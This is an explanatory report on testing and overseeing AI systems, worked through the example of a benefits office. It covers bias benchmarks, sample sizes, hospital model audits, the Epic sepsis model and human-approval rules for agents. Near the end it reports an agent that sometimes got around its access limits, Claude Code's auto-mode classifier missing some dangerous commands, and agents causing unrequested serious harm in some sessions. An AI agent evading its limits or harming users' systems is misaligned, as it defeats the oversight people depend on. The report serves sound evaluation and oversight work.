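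In November 2025, Anthropic published results from 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers on whether the tested model engaged equally with both requests, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and how often it refused. On the first measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. With 1,350 pairs, the margin of error on a score of 95% is a little over one percentage point, so the order of Grok 4 and Opus 4.1 could be due to chance.

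Anthropic's use of its own model to grade rivals invites suspicion, though the grader placed two of them above Claude. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts, and the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A model's score therefore depends partly on which standard of even-handedness the grader applies. Anthropic acknowledged that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

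For *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A model then graded each answer for five faults, such as presenting the model's own political opinions, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's slant. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed any political bias. The second figure is low partly because most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics. An agency whose staff use a model to summarize policy debates should expect a higher rate.

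Both companies chose their own prompts and definitions, and their results cover models that are now more than a year old. The tests also miss some kinds of slant. A model could argue equally well for both sides on request and still lean one way whenever a user asks which side is right. Testers can force a model to choose, but Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models may answer differently when they can respond freely, and that small changes in wording can alter the result.

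Another option is to ask people whether a model seems biased. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Participants saw most of the models as leaning left, but saw less of a lean when the researchers prompted a model to be neutral. The study measures perception, so an accurate answer could count as slanted if the facts favor one party. But the results suggest that the machine heuristic is weaker in politics, where people seem ready to suspect a machine of bias.

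A high score also doesn't show whether the failures all favor the same side. Suppose the benefits office tests its chatbot on 100 pairs about welfare policy, and the chatbot treats the two sides unevenly in 12 of them. If six favor each side, the chatbot is inconsistent. If 10 favor the same side, it probably has a slant, because chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 4% of the time. Staff should score the answers without knowing which ones support their own side. Because that is hard to arrange, the office should at least include scorers with different politics.

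The office can skip this test for the eligibility system. Vought makes a similar allowance for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, where truth-seeking is likely more relevant than ideological neutrality.

### Testing the eligibility system for group bias

Three-quarters of the office's 10,000 monthly applications are in English. Suppose the system gets 4% of these wrong and 8% of the rest. It then makes 300 errors among the 7,500 English applications and 200 among the other 2,500, which matches the overall error rate of 5%.

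The original audit of 200 cases was too small to reveal this. It would typically contain about 50 applications in other languages, with four of the 10 errors among them. Even if language made no difference, four or more of the errors would fall in that group about 22% of the time.

To plan a better test, the analyst needs to choose how often it may be wrong. A common choice is 5% significance and 80% power. The test then reports a gap that doesn't exist 5% of the time, and detects a real gap of the expected size 80% of the time. The number of cases needed in each group is

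n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²,

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.04 and 0.08, the square bracket is 0.112 and the bottom line is 0.0016, so *n* is about 550. The office would have to check 1,100 cases. At $6 each that costs $6,600, or $33,000 if careful blind checks cost five times as much.

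The analyst should draw equal numbers from the two groups. In an ordinary random sample, only a quarter of the cases would be in other languages, and the office would need about 1,700 checks for the same power. (To estimate the overall error rate from equal groups, the analyst has to give the English rate three times the weight of the other.)

### What a smaller office can do

An office with 600 applications a month might receive only 150 in other languages, so it would need almost four months to reach 550. It could spread the checks over a longer period if the system stays the same. It should set the total in advance, because an analyst who tests the data every month and stops at the first significant result will report too many false gaps.

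The office could also test only for a larger gap. About 180 cases per group are enough to tell a 4% error rate from a 12% one. If that test finds no difference, a gap as wide as eight points is unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. Several offices that use the same product could pool their results, and each could ask the provider for error rates by group.

Paired files need far fewer careful readings. The office takes 200 English applications, has them translated and runs both versions through the system. Caseworkers decide each case only once, since the right answer is the same in either language. Suppose the system gets 10 files right only in English and two right only in translation. As with the same split in the chatbot example, chance is an unlikely explanation. The method works like a political prompt pair, but the tester changes the applicant's language instead of the political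 side. It can miss problems that occur only in real applications, such as unfamiliar payslips from foreign employers.

A gap between groups may also have a cause that the office already knows about. The system gets 2% of online applications wrong and 9.5% of paper ones. If applicants who use other languages apply on paper more often, that alone could produce the whole difference:

| | English | Other languages |
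|---|---|---|
| Applications a month | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| Paper applications | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors on paper | 190 | 190 |
| Errors online | 110 | 10 |
| Overall error rate | 4% | 8% |
| Error rate if caseworkers correct every paper case | 1.5% | 0.4% |

This would still be group bias, because applicants who don't use English would face twice the error rate, but the remedy would be different. Translated files would show little or no difference, and a better language model might not help. The review of paper applications that the office was already considering would remove the disadvantage.

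That assumes the caseworkers find every error. If they can't read the applicant's language and catch only half of the errors in those 2,000 paper applications, 105 errors remain among the 2,500 applications in other languages, an error rate of 4.2%, almost three times the rate for English.

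## Testing on local cases and choosing how closely to monitor

The benefits office's view of where its errors occur is based on an audit that found only ten errors. Before relying on that view, the office needs a local evaluation large enough to decide what to do, and then it needs to check regularly whether the results still hold. Most organizations don't publish whether they do either. US hospitals are the best-measured exception, because a national survey collects this information from them.

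### How many hospitals test their models

The American Hospital Association runs the survey, with funding from a federal health technology office. It covers predictive AI, meaning models that estimate things like a patient's risk of infection or chance of missing an appointment. According to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), 71% of hospitals had such models in their electronic health records in 2024. Those hospitals reported whether they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models on their own data, or answered "don't know".

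| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored at least a few models after launch | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

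Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports better-known and much lower figures, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. They come from Nong and colleagues' analysis of the 2023 survey in *Health Affairs*. Nong and colleagues almost certainly counted a hospital only if it had tested most of its models, so the other 39% did not necessarily skip accuracy testing altogether. Both analyses use the same survey, MedTech Dive gives the same number of hospitals using models (1,696), and the 61% and 44% are close to the "all or most" figures for 2023.

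Two of the same researchers later used that rule explicitly in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which reported 2024 shares of 65.6% for accuracy, 52.9% for bias and 53.3% for monitoring. These are a little lower than Chang and colleagues' figures, probably because the analysis also included hospitals whose models run outside the health record.

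The stricter count is more useful to a patient because their care may depend on a single model. Hospitals improved a good deal in a year by that count, while the looser count hardly changed.

In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" about testing for accuracy, 21% about testing for bias and 18% about monitoring. After subtracting these and the hospitals that did some testing, only about 3% to 5% seem to have answered "none". The association asks whoever knows most about the hospital's health technology to answer, typically the chief information officer. Someone else may have done the testing, since 74% of hospitals held several people or groups accountable for it and only 41% included IT staff among them. But an information officer who doesn't know whether anyone tested a model can't use the results to decide how closely to monitor it.

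The survey also doesn't measure how good a hospital's tests are. A hospital that checked a model on 50 patients five years ago could give the same answer as one that checks thousands of patients every quarter. About half of hospitals responded in 2024. The American Hospital Association (2026) still asks about AI in this year's survey, but the 2024 results appear to be the latest published figures on testing.

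### Who tests less, and why

Independent hospitals are much less likely to test their models than hospitals that belong to a larger system. In 2024, 41% of independent hospitals had tested their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of system members. These figures seem to count hospitals that tested all or most of their models. In 2023, the shares were 44% and 66%. The small fall among independents could be chance, but the gap grew from 22 points to 35. Rural and government-owned hospitals were also less likely to test.

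For-profit hospitals had the highest rates, 83% for both accuracy and bias. In 2023 both figures were 85%. These matches suggest that a few chains each gave one answer for all their hospitals. If so, the 222 for-profit hospitals represent far fewer separate decisions.

Hospitals may skip tests because they lack money and expertise, or because they trust the vendor to have done the testing. Many could be relying on a vendor in this way, since four in five hospitals that use predictive AI get at least some of it from the company that supplies their health records.

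The evidence that money and expertise affect testing is stronger. Nong and colleagues found more testing among hospitals with higher profit margins and among those that build their own models, since building and testing models take similar skills. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the researchers' possible reasons for not testing: cost, missing skills, no financial incentive, a belief that testing isn't required, and underestimating the harm a model could do. The list doesn't include trust in the vendor. Among customers of the leading health-record vendor, 80% had tested for accuracy, compared with 52% of other vendors' customers. If trust in a big vendor were the main reason for not testing, the leading vendor's customers should test less, although they may also be richer.

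Money can't be the whole explanation. Before the survey, Nong interviewed leaders at 13 academic medical centers, which have more expertise than most hospitals. Nong told Tradeoffs that only four described considering equity at all when governing AI (*Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias*, 2025). Some centers had a standing committee that reviewed every tool, while others left the decision to one person.

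Beliefs about risk probably matter too. Hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up reported less testing than those that used them to predict inpatients' risks, and Nong and colleagues suspect that hospitals wrongly think administrative models are safe. Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, examined one such tool, which double-booked patients it predicted would miss their appointments. It based the prediction partly on ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. If both patients turned up, each got less time with the doctor. The health system chose to offer flexible appointments and help with transport instead.

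The survey had no question about how accurate hospitals thought their models were, so it can't show how much vendor trust reduces testing. Researchers could find out by offering free testing help to a random selection of small hospitals. If most accepted it, lack of means was the main obstacle, whereas hospitals that declined probably thought they didn't need it. Some might want to test but be unable to, because, as *When is AI “just another innovation”?* points out, a vendor that controls updates and performance monitoring can limit what its customers can inspect.

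### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before anyone had evaluated it independently.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, about 88% of its alerts were false, and its AUROC was 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis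 of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which combined three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65.

Clinicians using the model had little chance of discovering this, because they saw one alert at a time and even a good sepsis model produces many false alarms. A hospital also could not safely rely on another hospital's result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of the model produced values from 0.47 to 0.83.

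Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) reported how it performed in nine hospitals across four health systems. They used scores the model produced in real time during 227,091 hospital visits, including emergency visits. To compare the health systems fairly, they found the cutoff score in each one that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

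| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time, local testing supported the provider's figures. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites, and the four systems' results ranged from just below that to well above it. The new version also outperformed the old one at all four, where the old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 when the researchers ran it silently on the same patients.

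A hospital that knew only the AUROC would still have been badly prepared. If Michigan had copied Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. At its own cutoff of 14, it would have flagged about 800 visits with sepsis and more than 5,000 without it in four months. The hospital would then have had to examine those patients or find a way to silence some of the alerts.

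The bottom row of the table concerns patients the researchers left out because they already met the criteria for sepsis by the end of the first hour of a visit. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a cutoff that catches 60% of the remaining cases gives advance warning of only about 42% of all cases. Doctors may well recognize sepsis in someone who arrives with it, but a manager who is given the 60% figure should know that it excludes these patients.

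All four systems in the study had fine-tuned the model, so the results don't apply to a hospital that skips that step. The researchers also didn't test whether the alerts saved lives. They collected the data after launch, when an alert could have prompted a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that formed part of the study's definition of sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

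### Running a local evaluation

A benefits office could have the same problem with its records, because automation bias can make the system's mistakes look like correct decisions. A local evaluation therefore needs blind checks, as the belief audit did. It could go as follows:

1. Write down the decision that depends on the test. For the benefits office, the test has to show which side of the 3% break-even point the system is on.
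2. Draw recent cases at random from everything the system will handle, including paper applications. Test groups of applicants separately if there are enough cases.
3. Run the system silently, so that its results affect nobody and no caseworker sees them.
4. Have experienced caseworkers decide the same cases, then compare. Record the kind of each error as well as the number.
5. If the system produces a score, choose the cutoff from these results. Work out how many cases it would flag each week and whether the staff could handle them.
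6. Before launch, agree on how many cases to check each month, what result will prompt an investigation, and who can switch the system off.

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found that several of these steps recur in the health literature, including local validation before launch, a review schedule set in advance and explicit grounds for suspending a system. It presents them as a synthesis of others' recommendations and does not claim that anyone has validated them as a checklist. The case for step 6 is mostly practical, since people who already depend on a system will find it harder to agree on what counts as failure.

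Step 5 is easy to overlook because a test of accuracy alone doesn't cover it. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* argues that an organization should also require evidence that the output leads to a clear action and that the workflow can absorb it. If a fraud score flags 900 applications a week and the office has one investigator, the investigator will ignore most of the flags, however accurate they are.

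### How many cases to check

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of cases, the probability of checking *n* random cases without seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| How often the failure occurs | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost at $6 a check |
|---|---|---|
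| 1 in 20 | 59 | $354 |
| 1 in 50 | 149 | $894 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $1,794 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $17,970 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $179,736 |

As with Pieces' claimed hallucination rate, a clean sample doesn't prove the system never fails. After 300 clean checks, the failure rate could still be about 1%, which is 100 failures a month in this office. All these figures assume that reviewers recognize every failure they check. If they notice only half, the office needs about twice as many checks.

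Random checks are a slow way to find rare failures. A mistake that affects one application in 1,000 happens about ten times a month in this office. A monthly sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one, and the office would need 15 months of such samples, or 3,000 cases, for a 95% chance. It can look for these failures faster by making a few dozen test files with the problems it fears most, such as a missing payslip or two applicants with the same name. Those files can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens in real applications, so the office needs both methods.

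Estimating an error rate takes a different calculation, and this is where a wrong belief does damage. To estimate a rate to within a margin *d*, the usual planning formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where *p* is the rate the planner expects. Suppose the office wants to be within two percentage points. A manager who expects 2% will plan to check about 190 cases, while one who expects 5% will plan about 460. (If the manager only wanted to see one error, a belief in 2% would call for more checks than a belief in 5%, as the table shows. But seeing one error wouldn't tell the office whether to review everything.)

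The belief audit's 200 cases were therefore about as many as someone who trusted the provider would have chosen. They produced a range of 2.7% to 9.0% for the error rate, which left open whether full review was worth paying for. Finding 23 errors in 460 cases would narrow the range to 3.4% to 7.4% and settle the question, but a sample of that size would not always settle it. If the true error rate were 5%, the whole range would be above 3% about 70% of the time with 460 cases, compared with 42% with 200.

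The extra 260 checks cost $1,560, or $7,800 if careful blind checks cost five times as much. The office loses $40,000 for each month it wrongly goes without review. The manager who planned the smaller sample saved very little money. The manager used the right formula, and the only mistake was the 2% figure.

### Monitoring after launch

Suppose the larger test confirms that most errors are in paper applications, and caseworkers start to review all of those. The analyst now has to monitor the 6,000 online applications, where about 2% of results are wrong. Reviewing them all isn't worth the cost at that rate, but it would be if the rate rose to 5%, because $36,000 of checking would then prevent $60,000 of errors. The office would lose $24,000 for each month that nobody noticed the rise.

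How soon anyone notices depends mainly on the size of the monthly sample. The analyst also needs a rule for when to investigate, since some samples will contain extra errors by chance. Both rules below would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months.

| Online cases checked each month | Errors expected at 2% | Investigate if there are | Chance of noticing a rise to 5% in a given month | Average wait |
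|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 4 or more | 24% | 4.2 months |
| 200 | 4 | 9 or more | 67% | 1.5 months |

The larger sample costs another $900 a month and would save about $65,000 each time the error rate jumped to 5%. It pays for itself if such a jump happens once every six years. Blind checks cost five times as much, so the jumps would have to happen about once every 14 months to justify the larger sample, and a smaller one might be enough for a stable system.

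A manager who is sure that the rate will stay at 2% will think the extra $900 is wasted. Three quiet months with 50 checks each will strengthen that belief, but a system whose rate had risen to 5% would also stay quiet for three months about 44% of the time.

The office can save money by varying the number of cases it checks. It could check 200 in the week after a change and 200 a month for the rest of the quarter, then fewer if the results stay steady. It shouldn't stop checking entirely, because then the next unannounced change could go unnoticed until applicants complained.

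### When to test again

A model can get worse without anyone altering it. *The HALO Model*, a framework for managing AI in health systems, lists changes in patients, clinical practice, workflows and documentation as reasons a model may perform differently after launch than a hospital expected. All of these changes have equivalents in a benefits office.

| What changed | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
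| The model | The provider installs a new version | Saved cases on both versions, then a sample of new applications |
| The applicants | The office takes over a neighboring county's cases | A random sample from the new county |
| The workflow | Applicants start sending photographs of payslips instead of scans | Applications with photographs |
| The rules | The income limit rises | Applications close to the old and new limits |
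| The use | Managers start using the results to choose cases for fraud investigation | Everything, as if the system were new |
| The results | The monthly sample contains nine errors | A larger sample, sorted by type of application |

The sepsis study shows why a change in workflow belongs on the list. Health systems differ in how quickly they draw and process blood, which affects how many patients the model can score reliably in the first hour. If a hospital's laboratory slowed down, the model would reliably score fewer patients in that hour, even though the model itself had not changed.

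A new version may also be better than the one the office is using. In August 2025 more than 100 health care organizations were still using Epic's original sepsis model, although the new one did better in all four systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Those organizations could test both versions on the same cases to find out what they would gain by switching.

The office keeps the 460 applications that its caseworkers have already decided and tests each new version on them. This takes almost no staff time because the right answers are on file. The office should keep these cases from the provider, who could otherwise tune the system to them. It should also replace some every year, since old cases won't include new kinds of payslip or reflect new rules.

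The office's contract doesn't entitle it to notice of model changes, but rerunning the saved cases can reveal some of them. If the analyst runs the cases every month and 30 results suddenly differ from the month before, the provider has probably changed something. Some systems give slightly different answers each time, so the analyst should first run the cases several times in one week to learn how much variation is normal.

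Even a well-planned sample finds most mistakes after they have taken effect. If the system wrongly stops a family's payment on the 3rd and the analyst draws the sample on the 30th, the family may already have missed the rent.

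## Deciding which actions need human approval

An approval prompt could have protected that family by giving a caseworker the chance to refuse the suspension before it took effect. But prompts take staff time, and people who see too many may stop reading them. Each deployer therefore has to decide which actions an AI agent may take alone, and a deployer that misjudges the error rate may remove prompts that were worth keeping.

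### What a prompt is worth

Asking for approval is worth the cost when

error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of review.

The left side is the loss that an average review prevents. Suppose the benefits office wants an agent to act on the eligibility system's results, for example by starting payments. At each prompt, a caseworker skims a summary of the case. This review costs $3, half as much as rereading the file, and catches half of the wrong actions. Each wrong action that goes through costs $200.

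At the true error rate of 5%, a prompt prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 = $5 of losses, so it is worth its $3 cost. A manager who believes the provider's error rate of 2% will calculate that a prompt prevents only $2 of losses and will switch the prompts off. With 10,000 actions a month, the manager expects to save $10,000 a month but makes the office $20,000 a month worse off.

The same wrong belief would do no damage if the stakes were much lower or much higher:

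| Action | Loss if wrong | Value of a prompt at 2% | Value of a prompt at 5% | Worth $3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an applicant for another payslip | $20 | $0.20 | $0.50 | No, at either rate |
| Start a payment | $200 | $2 | $5 | Only at 5% |
| Suspend a family's payment | $1,000 | $10 | $25 | Yes, at either rate |

The manager's belief changes the decision only when a mistake costs between $120 and $300. An office that can't determine its error rate can still decide whether to require approval for actions where a mistake would cost less or more than that.

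The rule leaves out the cost of delay. Most of the actions waiting for approval are correct, and if waiting costs the applicant or the office more than $2 on average, prompts for new payments cost more than they save, even at a 5% error rate. A quick look may also be the wrong kind of check. At the same error rate, rereading the whole file for $6 would be better value than a quick look if it caught more than 80% of the errors.

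### How far agents go before someone steps in

The most detailed evidence on how long agents run alone comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*. Pan and colleagues ran its survey from July 28 to October 29, 2025, and also conducted 20 interview-based case studies. The table shows how many of the 86 deployed agents each figure covers. Its last column gives 95% Wilson intervals, which overstate the certainty of the results because they are calculated as if the respondents were a random sample.

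| Finding | Answers | Share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 60 | 68% | 56% to 79% |
| People check outputs as part of evaluation | 31 | 74% | 57% to 86% |
| Technical performance, including reliability, is the biggest challenge | 29 | 38% | 23% to 56% |

The 74% is better read as the share of teams that used human evaluation at all, because respondents could choose several methods and 52% also used an AI model as a judge. The study's abstract instead describes the 74% as agents that "depend primarily on human evaluation". Some of the human evaluation happened during development and had nothing to do with approving actions.

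The step limits are evidence of caution, and 47% of the agents took fewer than five steps. Distrust was one reason for the limits, and interviewees also mentioned the time that long runs take. A step limit is a crude safeguard because an agent can take a consequential action, such as suspending a payment, in its first few steps.

Some of the teams interviewed restricted their agents more directly. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigated software faults and proposed repairs, which engineers carried out. Three teams kept their agents in a sandbox, a copy of the system where mistakes can't affect real users. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but found that the agent could sometimes get around those limits.

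Restricting access can be better than asking for approval because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. The benefits office could let its agent draft a suspension without giving it the access needed to issue one. The survey is more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since, so teams may now allow longer runs.

### What companies say they allow

Trade surveys disagree about how many companies let AI act alone. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports on a May survey of 60 senior technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. No company fully allowed autonomous action. Five percent of retailers let agents carry out actions with human approval, and no firms in the other two industries let agents carry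 out any. If the 60 executives were split evenly among the three industries, that 5% would be one company.

Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports almost the opposite. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. For each of five kinds of AI, more than half said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. The share ranged from 54% for tools that generate text or code to 59% for chatbots and virtual agents.

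The questions probably explain much of the difference. The Vanson Bourne survey would count a chatbot as acting alone if it answers customers without a person reading each reply, but PYMNTS might class the same chatbot as having only look-up access. The five kinds of AI also included robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed office tasks and has run unattended for years.

Pogorelec points out that the managers were describing what they believed their teams were running. Some may be wrong. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of what their agents had permission to do.

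Companies can also want more AI autonomy than they are ready to allow. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) reports a Riverbed survey of IT managers and technology leaders in which 90% wanted agents to power autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% said their organization didn't want AI making operational decisions without human approval. A July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders suggests that this caution isn't new: 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore work (Fortune, 2025). These answers are about policy and trust, so they don't show how often a person approved an agent's action.

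### Why one survey's figure fell in a month

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys its readers and panel members about agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose companies used autonomous agents said they already let some changes to live systems go ahead without human review if they passed automated tests, or were building toward this within a year. In August the figure was 56%. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, considers whether the fall came from a change in who answered.

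The larger share of decision-makers in the August sample can't explain the fall in willingness to do without human review. People with the final say on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August, and they were more willing than others to do without review. Among decision-makers whose companies used agents, the share willing to do so fell from 88% to 61%. If decision-makers were as common at those companies as in the full sample, the overall figures imply a fall from about 65% to 50% among everyone else there. Had neither group changed its answers, the extra decision-makers would have raised the total to about 77%.

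Other differences between the samples might explain the fall. Each month's respondents were a separate, self-selected group, and August's companies could have had riskier uses for agents or worse experiences with them. July's figure may also have been unusually high. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports 66% for June, from 157 companies, while July's survey had only 108 respondents. Even with random samples, a fall from 66% to 56% could easily happen by chance.

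Practice seems to have changed less than plans. In June, 34% of companies already allowed some unreviewed changes, compared with 32% in August, while the share building toward it fell from 33% to 24%. (The June figures may include companies with no agents. If so, August's equivalent total is 47%, and the change since June is harder to dismiss.)

In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose companies tested agents before release said that an agent had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers during the past year. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a summary of the July survey, reports that companies with such failures were moving toward removing human approval faster than others. That may only be because companies with many agents have more failures and more approvals they would like to avoid. A failure could also make a company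 more cautious, but the surveys can't show whether one changed any particular company's mind.

### What users of a coding agent did

Usage logs avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, so the agent never had to ask permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

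Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users stopped it in about 9%.

Growing complacency could explain the rise in auto-approval. People who see an agent succeed many times may stop checking, as one of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees admitted doing. Anthropic acknowledges that they may interrupt more only because they give the agent harder tasks.

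Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users have found a better way to supervise, which is to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving every command. This is plausible for programmers, who can run the code to see if it works and undo most mistakes. But the averages don't show whether the people who auto-approved were the same people who interrupted.

Many interruptions were not attempts to catch errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic's model classified 32% as users supplying missing technical context or corrections and 17% as reactions to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% applies equally to new and experienced users, new users stepped in to correct or inform the agent in about 1.6% of turns and experienced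 users in about 2.9%.

The comparison may also reflect who becomes a heavy user more than how experience changes people. It covers only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out averaged about five a day. These users may have been willing to auto-approve from the start. Because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, some new users may have been approving commands manually only because they hadn't found the auto-approve setting.

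The logs are good evidence that heavy users supervise differently, but they can't show whether those users supervise better, because nobody counted the harmful actions those users missed. Researchers could test this fairly by giving new and experienced users the same tasks with the same planted mistakes, then counting how many each group stopped in time.

Watching an AI system and interrupting it when something goes wrong would be riskier in a benefits office. A caseworker who notices a wrongful suspension a minute too late can reverse it in the records, but the payment may already have failed to reach the bank. Anthropic notes that the shift to this kind of oversight may be slower, or take another form, where checking a result requires as much expertise as producing it.

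Anthropic also looked at individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes misclassified ones with no human involvement as having some. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise complex work less even if they don't trust the agent more.

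### When the provider changes the default

A provider can change how much its customers supervise an agent without persuading them of anything. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an opt-in alternative in which an automated classifier checks each action and allows or blocks it. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

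On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people who had never chosen a setting would see a notice and then start in auto mode. Those who had chosen a different setting might be asked once whether to switch. Nothing would change for teams whose administrator had fixed the setting, and large organizations on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in. In an October update, Anthropic announced that the following week it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

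Suppose the benefits office's analyst uses Claude Code on a Team plan to maintain the scripts that feed applications into the eligibility system. The analyst approves 60 commands on August 13 but, after dismissing a notice, approves none on August 17. A survey on either day would show the same confidence in the agent, and the director might keep telling auditors that a person approves each command.

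The old default had not guaranteed careful supervision either. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, though a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. Users' settings are better evidence. About 48% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

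The new default replaced human review with an automated check for users who had read every prompt. It added a check for users who had allowed all Python commands, because auto mode ignores rules that broad.

Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. It also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The second comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

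Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company also has a commercial interest in the new default, since auto mode lets customers leave its agents working for hours.

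The case for the change looks fairly strong for coding, but it would be a mistake to apply the 89% to benefits decisions. The classifier mainly checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Starting a payment for a family whose income is slightly over the limit is none of these, so a similar check might well let it through.

### Choosing the office's settings

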